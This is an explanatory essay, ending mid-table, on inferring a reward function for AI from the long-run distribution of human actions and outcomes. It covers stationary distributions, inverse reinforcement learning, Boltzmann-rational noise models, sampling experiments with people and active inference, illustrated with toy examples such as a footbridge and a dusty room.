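# Learning a reward function from the long-run distribution of human actions and outcomes

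## The proposal and the terms it uses

Suppose an AI system has thirty years of records of what the residents of one town did (repaired things, moved house, opened and closed shops, went to the doctor or stayed away) and what happened afterwards. Its job is to help the residents get what they want, but nobody has told it what that is. One proposal from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, uses the long-run pattern of actions and outcomes that people settle into when they go on living in the same surroundings. If people act on their preferences, the pattern should contain evidence of them, and a system might infer from it a rule that scores how good each situation is. The AI would then pursue a high score, or it would take the pattern itself as its target.

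### A bridge with two states

The terms come from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and what people do in it. A small part of the town is enough to introduce these terms.

Each month, the town's footbridge is in one of two *states*, sound or broken, and the residents choose one of two *actions*, working on it or leaving it alone. Their *policy* is the probability of each action in each state. In this example, they work on a sound bridge with probability 0.5 and on a broken one with probability 0.75. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A sound bridge breaks within the month with probability 0.02 if the residents work on it and 0.18 if they don't. Work restores a broken bridge with probability 0.4, and without work it stays broken.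 The AI lacks the *reward function*, which assigns each state, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is.

Policy and dynamics together fix how often the bridge changes state. A sound bridge breaks with probability 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10, and a broken one comes back with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The *stationary distribution* is the share of time that such an unchanging process spends, in the long run, in each state. To find it, note that breakages and repairs must balance. If m is the share of sound months, then

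0.10 m = 0.30 (1 − m), so m = 0.75.

The bridge is sound in 75% of months. Multiplying the share of months in each state by the policy's action probabilities gives the shares for state-action pairs: 37.5% of months are sound with work, 37.5% sound without, 18.75% broken with work and 6.25% broken without. An observer can recover the policy from these four numbers by division, but not from the 75% figure alone.

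### When there is a long run

Some processes have no single long-run distribution. Schinazi (2025), in *An elementary proof of existence and uniqueness of stationary distributions*, proves the textbook result that a process with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution, with a positive share for every state, if it can eventually get from each state to every other. The existence proof starts from any distribution and averages the distributions of the first k months. One more month changes that average by at most 2/k, so a limit of such averages as k grows is a distribution that another month leaves unchanged. For uniqueness, Schinazi considers any quantity whose value in each state equals its expected value one month later. If the quantity is at its highest in some state, it must be just as high in every possible next state, and in every state after that. Since the process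 can reach every state, the quantity is the same everywhere. It follows by linear algebra that there can be only one stationary distribution.

The condition can fail if some changes to the town are permanent. Suppose the residents may one day replace the bridge with either a ferry or a tunnel, and will never reverse that choice. Then two long runs are possible, and chance determines which one the records show. A fixed rhythm is less of a problem. A market held every second day is in the square half of the time, even though the chance of finding it there on a given day never approaches a half.

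The speed of convergence matters more in practice. Any departure from the bridge's long-run 75% is multiplied by 0.6 each month (1 − 0.10 − 0.30), so a year after a collapse, the chance that the bridge is sound is within 0.2 percentage points of its long-run value. For a second bridge with both rates a hundred times smaller, the long-run share is still 75%, but the monthly factor is 0.996. Halving a departure then takes more than fourteen years, and almost a quarter of it remains after thirty. Housing and land ownership are probably closer to the second bridge than to the first.

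For a society that changes, "long-run" can mean either the average over the years on record or where today's policy and dynamics would eventually lead if they stayed fixed. The two agree only if the policy and dynamics have been stable for long enough. Economists face the same issue with national incomes, and Fiaschi and Johnson (2025) show how to test for it in *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita*. Using data on 102 countries from 1970 to 2019, they compare the transition probabilities estimated for different periods. Where these look alike, they check whether the next state depends only on the present one. If it does, transitions over two periods must equal the one-period transitions applied twice. Treating the town's records as a sample from one long run would require both checks.

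The word "share" is also ambiguous. If a quarter of the residents are ill at any moment, everyone may be ill a quarter of the time, or the same quarter may be ill for life, and counting how many people are ill cannot distinguish these cases.

### From behaviour to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs the other way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, either to acquire a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system is optimising. In the long-run setting, a reward function r explains a policy π if

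Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ Σ μ′(s, a) r(s, a) for every alternative policy π′,

where μ and μ′ are the long-run shares of each state-action pair under π and π′. No other way of behaving would have earned more on average.

The footbridge shows how demanding this is. Give a sound month 1 point and a broken month 0, and charge c points for a month's work. The residents earn 0.75 − 0.5625c on average. Constant work would earn 0.952 − c, which is more whenever c is below about 0.46. Repairing a broken bridge without ever maintaining a sound one would earn 0.690 − 0.310c, which is more whenever c is above about 0.24. Between them these two alternatives beat the residents at every price of labour, so no reward of this shape makes what they do optimal. (A reward of zero everywhere does, trivially, because then all behaviour is optimal.)

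IRL therefore needs a *noise model*, an assumption about how actual behaviour departs from the best behaviour. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, people make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. A common model treats them as *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so worse actions are rarer but do occur. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the formula as

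P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and the best actions afterwards, and β sets how reliably people pick the better action. An IRL algorithm inverts the formula to infer differences in value from how often people take each action. The residents work on a broken bridge three times as often as they leave it, so β times the difference in value is ln 3, or about 1.1. They work on a sound bridge exactly half of the time, so the two actions must have equal value in that state. The lapses that ruled out every possible penalty for labour can now be used to measure differences in value, but only because the model assumes that people err less often when the difference is larger.

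Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, come closest to working out the proposal for a whole population. A mean-field game models a population so large that each member responds to the crowd as a whole. In a stationary equilibrium, each member's policy is the best reply to the crowd, and those policies together reproduce the crowd. The method starts from the long-run distribution and the long-run averages of chosen features of behaviour. Among all policies that keep the distribution unchanged and match the averages, it selects the one with the highest causal entropy, roughly the most random. It recovers the reward implicitly, through this matching. In two simulated examples, one on the spread of malware and one on consumer choice, the recovered policies came close to the original ones.

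The proposal makes strong assumptions. The long-run statistics must be known, the constraints use the true dynamics, and every possible policy must lead to a well-behaved long run. It also assumes that all members have the same reward function and that each pursues it individually. A reward that explains what each driver wants from the road differs considerably from a goal the town has for its traffic.

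### Five premises

As an argument about AI, the proposal needs five things to be true.

1. **Behaviour has settled.** The records come from one unchanging process with one stationary distribution, and they cover enough of it. See *Existing harms, changing values and an AI that alters its own evidence*.
2. **The behaviour pursues something.** Errors aside, people's choices aim at outcomes they care about. Floods, habit and a lack of alternatives produce stable patterns as well. See *When long-run frequency measures preference* and *What long-run observations cannot settle*.
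3. **One reward function describes that something.** The society has an *implicit objective*, a goal that its behaviour looks as if it pursued, whether or not anyone holds it. See *Whether a society has an objective to infer* and *How economists have inferred objectives from outcomes*.
4. **The distribution is enough to compute the reward.** The simplest method, the *log-frequency estimate*, sets the reward of a state to the logarithm of its long-run share of time. For the bridge that gives −0.29 for sound and −1.39 for broken. See *When long-run frequency measures preference* for when this is right, and *Computing a reward from actions and their costs* and *Computing a reward from outcomes alone* for methods that use more information.
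5. **An AI given the reward or the distribution would act acceptably.** See *Copying present outcomes or maximising a learned reward*, and again *Existing harms, changing values and an AI that alters its own evidence*.

The last premise covers two different kinds of AI. A *matching* AI acts so that outcomes occur as often as they do now, and would leave the bridge broken one month in four. A *maximising* AI acts to make the inferred reward as high as possible, and would keep the bridge sound whatever harm this did to things the reward leaves out. Matching requires no reward function, so the matching version would still be viable if societies turned out to have no single objective. Its defenders would only have to show that behaviour has settled and that more of the same is acceptable.

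Both machines resemble existing methods that work on a smaller scale. *f-IRL* (2020) presents an algorithm that turns an expert's state distribution into a reward function. The algorithm also accepts a distribution that a person writes down. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) use active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, and learn those preferences from experts. An expert is a much easier case than a town because someone has already decided that the expert is worth learning from.

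### Imitating, rating and asking

Alignment researchers have other ways to find out what people want, and the nearest is imitation, where the AI copies the action that people take in each state. An imitator would skip maintenance in half of all sound months even if it had a machine that could do it overnight. A reward function can rank actions that nobody in the town has ever taken. Alkır and colleagues argue similarly for IRL that imitation is often computationally simpler, but a reward describes the reasons for the behaviour and may carry over to new environments. Matching is between imitation and learning a reward, since the AI copies outcomes but can choose how to produce them.

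Learning from ratings requires people to judge behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies this method. The town's residents just lived under whatever prices and constraints they faced there, without making any such comparisons.

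Another approach is to ask people what they prefer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes a method that collects stated pairwise comparisons from different members of a society and groups the members by how similar their priorities are. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a scheme by Liscio and colleagues with three separate steps: find the values that matter in a society, estimate each member's priorities among them, and combine these into a system for the whole society. The long-run distribution of actions and outcomes already combines people's priorities. It gives more weight to people who had more money, votes or spare time, and no one chose those weights. This seems to me the most important difference from asking, and it is easy to overlook when the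 data are plentiful.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much the proposal could achieve depends on whether it is ambitious or narrow value learning. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines the ambitious kind as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function should capture what humans care about, so that an AI optimising it can do better for people than they could themselves. Shah treats this as a question of definition and allows unrealistically rich data, including the behaviour of people in simulated worlds with fake memories. His *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) defines the narrow kind as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. Imitation is the simplest form, and Shah also counts most work on IRL as narrow because it usually aims to match a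 demonstrator.

Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, distinguishes the two kinds of learning by time horizon. Ambitious value learning infers a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, a machine could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Narrow value learning infers nearer-term preferences, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano doubts that there is always a unified fact about what a person wants in the ambitious sense. He also thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears to, because a machine could learn that people have the instrumental goal of "remaining in effective control" of their AI systems.

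By these definitions, matching is narrow and maximising is ambitious. But the maximising version has far poorer data than Shah assumes, because the data come from one history in one environment. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through action, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He proposes that human values have a rational structure, which would let a model infer some values from others. A long-run distribution doesn't contain this structure, so someone would have to add it.

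### Where the idea comes from

The proposal has no founding text. The LessWrong post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes software that uses large amounts of evidence about humans to find the simplest utility function that best explains their behaviour when plugged into an ideal optimiser. The post rejects this naive version because the best-fitting function would model too much. *Inferring human values for safe AGI design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a single human's values from behaviour. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* applies the reasoning to outcomes. For example, if a floor is clean, people must want it clean, since otherwise someone would have walked across it in dirty shoes. The section *Computing a reward from outcomes alone* covers Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, an algorithm based on this idea.

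The research agenda *Learning Normativity* objects to the whole family. It argues that what people actually do carries a lot of information about norms, but that norms come out of a complex negotiation and need not maximise any set of values.

In 2019 Jade Bishop raised the population-wide version of the idea on LessWrong. She asked whether IRL, applied to enough people, would give a "good enough" approximation of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. She reasoned that the estimate would improve with every person the system observed, and that nobody's brain needed to contain an actual reward function as long as a neural network could approximate the behaviour. She conceded that individual behaviour might not converge on the extrapolated wishes at all.

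In reply, she was referred to Shah's series of essays on value learning. Their main argument is that an AI can do better than people only if it has a good model of their mistakes, even with unlimited data. Bishop responded with a story from a friend, who once bought peanut M&Ms without wanting them and noticed only afterwards. On another day, in the same place, the friend was hungry and bought them because she did want them. Bishop could see no way to tell the intended purchase from the unintended one by watching, and began to suspect that the problem was the human data rather than the algorithm.

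## When long-run frequency measures preference

As a formula, the log-frequency estimate is

r(s) = log μ(s) + constant.

Here μ is the stationary distribution and log is the natural logarithm. The constant is arbitrary because only differences between states matter. For the footbridge, the difference between sound and broken is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. A difference of one unit means that one state takes up about 2.7 times as much time as the other.

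The formula gives a value to anything with a long-run frequency. If 70% of days in the town are dry and 30% are wet, it gives dry weather 0.85 units more than rain, although nobody chose either. Interpreting these values as preferences therefore requires an argument that connects frequency to preference.

### Why a logarithm

*A conversion between utility and information* (2009) shows that three axioms force utility to be logarithmic in probability, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) states them for a decision-maker: utilities are real numbers, gains in utility add up, and events with higher utility are more probable. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) illustrates the second axiom with a breakfast. The utility of coffee and a croissant should equal, up to a constant, the utility of the coffee plus the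 utility of the croissant given the coffee. The corresponding probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

The third requirement assumes what the proposal has to show. The 2010 paper acknowledges this and calls it a "teleological" interpretation, in which A is more probable than B because A is more desirable. The 2011 paper adds that one can rewrite any probability in this form, which would include the probability of rain. So the axioms determine the formula's form if frequency follows desire, but they don't establish whether it does.

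A second argument starts from behaviour. Suppose that people act so that the long-run distribution μ makes

Σ μ(s) r(s) − Σ μ(s) log μ(s)

as large as possible. The first sum is average reward. The second, with its minus sign, is the entropy of μ, which is highest when time is spread evenly over the states. Suppose also that people can reach any distribution they like. Moving a little time from state s to state t then changes the total at the rate

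[r(t) − log μ(t)] − [r(s) − log μ(s)].

At the maximum, no such move increases the objective, so r(s) − log μ(s) must be the same for every state. Therefore μ(s) is proportional to exp(r(s)), and taking logarithms gives the estimate.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) uses an objective with the same two terms and adds a factor β that weights reward against entropy, so that the preferred distribution is proportional to exp(βr). Log μ then equals βr plus a constant, and the frequencies determine reward only up to an unknown scale. For example, a bridge that is sound 75% of the time could reflect a mild preference for soundness pursued carefully or a strong one pursued carelessly.

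Da Costa and colleagues mention keeping options open as one reason behaviour might favour entropy. Another possible reason is limited thought. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018) describes a decision-maker who starts from a default and considers one candidate after another. The longer they deliberate, the closer their choice probabilities get to exp(γU), where U is utility and γ sets the precision. If they stop early, their choices are still close to the default. Neither explanation fits the footbridge very well. Nobody wants it broken now and then for variety, and the months when it is broken have more to do with weather and budgets than with unfinished deliberation.

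This assumption also differs from Boltzmann-rationality, which puts the randomness in people's actions rather than in the outcomes. The two agree when people can go directly from any state to any other, as when they pick a place for lunch. Today's choice doesn't restrict tomorrow's, so people pick each place with probability proportional to exp(r), and its long-run share of visits equals that probability.

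The bridge also fails the reachability condition. Even constant work keeps it sound only 95.2% of the time, or 20 times as often as it is broken. The estimated reward for a sound bridge can therefore exceed that for a broken one by at most log 20, or 3.0 units, even if the residents would give up almost anything to keep it open. *Computing a reward from actions and their costs* covers methods that correct for dynamics and effort.

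### People as a sampling algorithm

There is one setting in which frequencies measure preferences by design. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a statistical method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. The computer holds a current item, proposes a random alternative, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the target the stationary distribution of the chain. In 2008 Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, handed the accepting and rejecting to a person. They had noticed that one valid acceptance rule was the same as the Luce choice rule, an old model of how people choose between two options. In terms of utility u, a person who currently has x switches to y with probability

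P(y over x) = exp u(y) / (exp u(x) + exp u(y)).

Suppose that y comes up as an alternative to x with probability q, and x as an alternative to y with the same probability. Try the distribution μ(x) = exp u(x) / Z, where Z makes the shares add up to one. The flow from x to y is then

μ(x) · q · P(y over x) = (q/Z) · exp u(x) · exp u(y) / (exp u(x) + exp u(y)).

Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow from y to x equals the flow from x to y. Statisticians call this detailed balance. Since the flows between every pair of options cancel, μ is stationary, and it is the only stationary distribution by the result that Schinazi proves.

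Suppose a resident who chooses between three cafés in this way ends up making 60%, 30% and 10% of visits to them. If we set the utility of the least visited café to zero, the three utilities are log 6 = 1.79, log 3 = 1.10 and 0. Switches between the first two cafés balance. If each of the other cafés comes up as the alternative half of the time, the resident switches from the first to the second on 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 10% of occasions, and from the second to the first on 0.3 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 10%.

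Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on a distribution they had taught the participants, so they already knew what answer it should give. People learned to tell drawings of fish-farm fish from ocean fish by their height. The farm fish followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. The ocean fish were equally likely to have any height within a range. Between blocks of training, participants saw two fish and picked the one from the farm. One fish was the current state of a chain and the other was a random variation on it, and whichever they picked became the next state. Each person ran three interleaved chains from different starting heights.

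After the researchers discarded roughly the first 20 trials, the average heights in the chains corresponded well to the means that people had learned. The spread was also larger for the groups that had learned a wider curve, although it tended to be too large. This is good evidence that settled choices can reveal something in people's heads, at least when an experimenter controls what they choose between. But the researchers excluded eight of the fifty people recruited because their chains never crossed, which meant there was no sign that they had settled. The experiment also had only one variable, while a town has thousands, and nobody can start a town three times from different places to see whether it ends up the same.

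The fish experiment measured beliefs about a category, not preferences, and this difference affects the scale of the inferred utilities. In the method's original form, an object's frequency is proportional to its probability within the category. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) lists choice utilities among the other quantities the method could measure, and there too frequency is proportional to the utility itself, not to its exponential. On that scale, the three cafés would have utilities of 6, 3 and 1 instead of 1.79, 1.10 and 0.

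Both scales rank the cafés in the same order, but they rank some gambles differently. An even chance of the first or third café is worth 3.5 on one scale, more than the second café's 3, but 0.90 on the other, less than the second café's 1.10. An AI that maximises expected reward would constantly have to weigh up risks like this, and it can't work out which scale to use from the frequencies alone.

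In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added to each. For a standard type of noise, this gives the exponential version of the Luce rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. They also replace the choice between two options with a slider, which a participant uses to adjust one feature at a time over its whole range.

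In one of their experiments, long-run frequency comes close to measuring preference. They asked 134 people to make three-note chords as pleasant as possible by adjusting one of two musical intervals. They ran 50 chains of 40 steps, with a different person for each step in a chain. The chains started at random and gradually concentrated on the intervals of the Western tuning system, with peaks at familiar chords such as the major triad and dips at the semitone and the tritone. The researchers then had 168 people rate chords for pleasantness. Ratings rose as the chains ran on, and the chords at the peaks scored higher than ordinary samples from the chains.

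That agreement is encouraging, but the participants were judging by a single criterion, and moving the slider had no downside for them. They were also mostly from the US and India, and Harrison and colleagues point out that people from different cultures perceive consonance differently. The noise in their model can include differences between people as well as individual lapses, which matters when many people contribute to one chain (see *Whether a society has an objective to infer*).

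Even in the laboratory, motivated people often choose the better option more consistently than the Luce rule predicts. Sanborn and colleagues allow for this with an exponent γ, which preserves the order of the options but makes it impossible to recover the sizes of the differences between them. They also note that the rule fits choices between two options well but doesn't seem to extend to choices among more than two.

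The other weakness is speed. Harrison and colleagues compared two-way choices with a slider by having people find the colours of words such as "lemon" and "lavender". After chains of 30 two-way choices, many of the colours matched the word poorly. The slider did clearly better. Outside the experiment, few people get close to 30 well-chosen alternatives to, for example, the house they live in.

### When some options come up more often

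The proof needs y to come up as an alternative to x as often as the reverse. In an experiment the computer sees to that, but in a town nobody does. Suppose that each option y comes up with its own probability a(y), whatever people are currently doing. Detailed balance now requires

μ(x) · a(y) · P(y over x) = μ(y) · a(x) · P(x over y),

and the solution is μ(x) ∝ a(x) exp u(x). Frequency equals availability times exponentiated utility, so the log-frequency estimate returns u(x) + log a(x) and treats all of it as reward.

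Suppose a resident likes the car and the train equally, but the car is available nine times as often because the train runs rarely and stops far from home. The resident uses the car 90% of the time, so the estimated reward for the car is log 9, or 2.20 units, higher than for the train. The resident would also use the car 90% of the time if both were equally available and the resident really preferred the car by 2.20, or if the resident preferred the train by 2.30 and the car were available ninety times as often. With the right availabilities, any set of preferences can produce any set of frequencies.

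Records of what people do from month to month don't help much by themselves. If each month brings one offer, the car with probability 0.9 and the train with probability 0.1, car users switch to the train in 5% of months and train users switch to the car in 45%. This looks like a strong preference for cars. An observer who also recorded the offers would see that people accept a change half of the time in either direction, and would correctly conclude that they are indifferent. The AI therefore needs data about the options that people had and turned down, which sales figures and traffic counts leave out. If the offer probabilities a(x) are known, the correction is to subtract log a(x). Statisticians make an equivalent correction when a sampling algorithm proposes some items more often than others.

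Harrison and colleagues ran into a form of this problem when they used the slider method on faces. A neural network trained on photographs from Flickr generated the faces, and participants adjusted them to look "trustworthy", "intelligent" or "fun". If such a network produces more men than women, the chains will probably contain more men too, whatever the participants think. A follow-up experiment found substantial biases in the training photographs, which the researchers say may have contributed to the number of white faces in the results. An observer who saw only the final faces would attribute the whole imbalance to the participants.

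Availability is itself partly a product of what people want. The town has more roads than railways because earlier residents voted and paid for roads. But the log a(x) term would then reflect the wishes of whoever had influence over transport when the roads were built, and the estimate would add these to the wishes of today's travellers as if they belonged to the same people.

### Active inference and the steady state

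Active inference, the theory behind the expert-learning method of Shin and colleagues, goes further than the log-frequency estimate by treating the long-run distribution as preference itself. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) start from the physics of systems that persist and have a boundary separating them from their environment. Such a system has a steady-state distribution, to which it returns after a disturbance. They equate this distribution with "the agent's preferences", and describe a preference as "something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". According to the theory, agents act to keep surprise low, where an outcome's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. On this view, the log-frequency estimate is correct whenever there is a steady state, because reward is surprise with the sign reversed.

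Long-run frequency is quite plausible as a measure of preference for living bodies. An animal has to keep its temperature within a narrow range to survive, so its usual temperatures are also the ones that are good for it. Evolution provides this link between frequency and benefit. A similar link is much harder to find for a town, since towns can persist for centuries with bad housing and polluted water.

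Is equating preference with long-run frequency a discovery about agents or a definition of the word "preference"? Advocates of this view have raised the same question about reinforcement learning. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, argue that reinforcement learning defines reward in a circle. Someone goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and we know coffee is rewarding because they go to the café. In their own approach, an agent can learn its preferences from the outcomes it achieves, and they acknowledge that it may settle into a niche that looks "reward minimising" in reinforcement learning terms. But this seems at least as circular. If whatever an agent settles into counts as what it prefers, then it could never settle into something that is bad by its own standards.

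In practice, people who build active inference agents treat preferences and long-run behaviour as separate. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) explains that the designer generally has to specify the preference distribution in advance, because the agents can't usually learn what they should do. The paper describes this as equivalent to designing a reward function.

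Their experiment also shows how far long-run frequency can diverge from preference. Agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite one, in episodes of five steps. One group had a preference distribution with most of its probability on the goal tile and received no intermediate goals. These agents were on the goal tile 14.2% of the time. Since every episode began on the starting tile, they must have spent at least 20% of their time there, so the log-frequency estimate would rank the starting tile above the goal the designers gave them. Returning the agents to the start every five steps kept them from reaching a steady state of their own, which is a fair objection to this comparison, but people also face setbacks, for instance when they lose a job or a flood destroys a bridge.

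Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, compares active inference with microeconomics. The subsumption thesis is that expected utility, the standard economic account of choice, is a special case of active inference. Some of the evidence for it comes from a maze in which a reward lies to the left or the right and a cue shows which. Advocates of the thesis reported that an expected-utility agent ignores the cue and gambles. Kuhn replies that such an agent would compare whole plans. If the reward is worth 1 and a wrong turn is final and worth −1, gambling has an expected value of 0 and checking the cue first has a value of 1, so the agent checks.

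Kuhn's second example is a paraglider who can climb a 1 km mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5 km mountain with a 40% chance. Failure on either lands the paraglider in a chasm, which is worth nothing. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 km and the same uncertainty, so the active inference agent is indifferent. An economist can also represent a cautious paraglider, who prefers the lower mountain, by giving height diminishing marginal utility. As with the two café scales, how people feel about risk is extra information that someone has to supply.

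Kuhn does find a way to translate between the theories. It adds to the economic agent a limit on how far deliberation can move it from a prior, meaning the distribution it would follow without deliberating. The result is

P*(s) ∝ P(s) exp(βU(s)),

where P is the prior, and Kuhn takes P* as the agent's preference distribution. With this choice the two kinds of agent act identically when they can observe the state of the world, though their objectives differ when they can't. The formula has the same form as the one for availability, with the prior in the place of a(x). If the prior follows what is on offer, a resident who likes cars and trains equally has a "preference distribution" of 90% car.

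With β = 1, the translation also requires either that utility be proportional to reward, apart from a constant, or that active inference allow each agent its own utility function. Otherwise the preference distributions of the two theories do not match. Kuhn doubts that the second option is compatible with a theory meant to derive behaviour from physics without subjective values. The equivalence therefore depends on putting in the right preferences at the start, which makes the identification look like a definition. A modeller can still use that definition to predict behaviour from a chosen preference distribution, but it gives an AI no evidence for inferring preferences from behaviour alone.

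Kuhn points out that this matters a good deal for welfare economics, which bases its idea of welfare on individuals who maximise expected utility. If preference were defined as the steady state, the residents whose bridge is broken one month in four would already have exactly what they prefer, and no record of their behaviour could show otherwise.

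## Computing a reward from actions and their costs

Counting how often each state occurs leaves out the actions people took to bring it about and the costs of those actions. An observer who also records actions and knows the dynamics can correct for both.

Take a room that is either clean or dusty. If the resident cleans it, it is clean the next day. Otherwise a clean room turns dusty half of the time, and a dusty one stays dusty. The resident cleans on 10% of clean days and 30% of dusty days. A clean room therefore turns dusty with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a dusty one becomes clean with probability 0.30. If m is the share of dusty days, then

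0.45 (1 − m) = 0.30 m, so m = 0.6.

The log-frequency estimate assigns a dusty room a reward that is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than a clean room's. But the resident cleans three times as often when the room is dusty, which suggests that they don't like dust.

### Why a noise model is necessary

The resident can't produce every long-run distribution. The room must become dusty as often as it becomes clean, so half the share of "clean room, left alone" has to equal the share of "dusty room, cleaned". Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, use such balance conditions to describe all the long-run distributions that behaviour can produce. These conditions, and the requirement that shares are never negative and add up to one, define a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube, often in many dimensions. The average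 reward is the sum of each share times its reward, so it is linear on this shape.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the shape for discounted frequencies, which give later visits less weight. In that case, the polytope consists of all mixtures of the frequencies produced by deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Its dimension is at most the number of states multiplied by the number of actions minus one, which for the room is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2.

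For the room's long-run shares, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the results of three simple rules:

- never clean, so that every day is dusty
- always clean, so that every day is clean and includes cleaning
- clean only when the room is dusty, so that two thirds of days are clean and one third are dusty

A fourth rule, cleaning the room only when it is already clean, adds no corner. Under that rule, the room stays in the state it started in. Neu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every policy has a single stationary distribution.

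The resident's actual shares are 4% clean with cleaning, 36% clean without, 18% dusty with cleaning and 42% dusty without. These shares are a mixture of 42% of the first corner, 4% of the second and 54% of the third. Average reward is linear in the shares, so the resident's average reward is the same mixture of the three rules' average rewards. Because all three weights are positive, this mixture can equal the largest of the three only if all three are equal. So the resident's behaviour is exactly optimal only under rewards that give all three rules, and therefore all policies, the same average reward.

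The same reasoning applies to any number of states. If people take each action some of the time in every state, their behaviour lies in the interior of the polytope, and a linear function can have its maximum there only if it is constant over the polytope. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves the corresponding result for the discounted case.

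The simplest flat reward is a constant, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of observation can rule it out. Other flat rewards have gains and losses that cancel in the long run whatever the resident does. For example, a reward could subtract a fixed amount whenever the room becomes clean and add it back whenever the room becomes dusty. None of these rewards contains any information about what the resident wants.

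Restricting the form of the reward doesn't help. If a clean day is worth u and cleaning costs k, the three rules yield 0, u − k and (2u − k)/3, which are equal only when u and k are both zero. For the same reason, no price of labour could make the footbridge residents' behaviour optimal, because in both states they sometimes work and sometimes don't.

### The Boltzmann solution

A noise model explains why the resident is inside the triangle. Suppose the resident is Boltzmann-rational, and measure reward in units that make β equal to 1. Let g be the long-run average per day and h(s) the relative value of state s, meaning how much better it is to start there, counting all that follows. The value of an action is then

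Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + E[h(next state)],

where the expectation uses the dynamics for that state and action. The resident takes each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − h(s)), and h(s) is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + g + h(s) − E[h(next state)].

This is the long-run equation of Neu and colleagues, solved for the reward. The first term, log π(a|s), is zero for an action that people always take and more negative for rarer actions. On its own, it would be the reward of someone who ignores the future consequences of their actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many IRL methods implicitly treat people as short-sighted in this way.

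The last two terms, h(s) − E[h(next state)], correct for foresight by measuring how much the action is expected to lower the resident's prospects. If people often do something that makes their future worse, it must be rewarding at the time, but they may dislike things they often do that improve their future, such as cleaning.

The term g is the same for every state and action, and it sets the zero point of the reward. It is the average of reward plus entropy, because the noisy policy is the one that maximises that sum. "Value" means something slightly different here than in the earlier description of Boltzmann-rationality, because the resident expects to keep choosing noisily rather than to take the best actions afterwards.

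Cao and colleagues prove a version for people who discount the future, in which a discount factor multiplies the expected next value and g disappears. Using the long-run average avoids having to know how impatient people are. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023) give this as their reason for developing algorithms for the long-run average in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*.

The observer can compute log π from the records, but h is unknown. Any choice of h gives a reward that explains the behaviour (see *What long-run observations cannot settle*), so finding a unique reward requires a further assumption about its form.

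### Solving the dusty room

Assume that the reward is a state term minus a cost of cleaning. A clean day is worth u more than a dusty one, cleaning costs k in either state, and a dusty day without cleaning counts as zero. Only differences in relative value matter, so set h to zero for a dusty room and to H for a clean one. The expected next value is H after cleaning, H/2 after leaving a clean room alone, and 0 after leaving a dusty one alone. The formula gives four equations:

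| State and action | Reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
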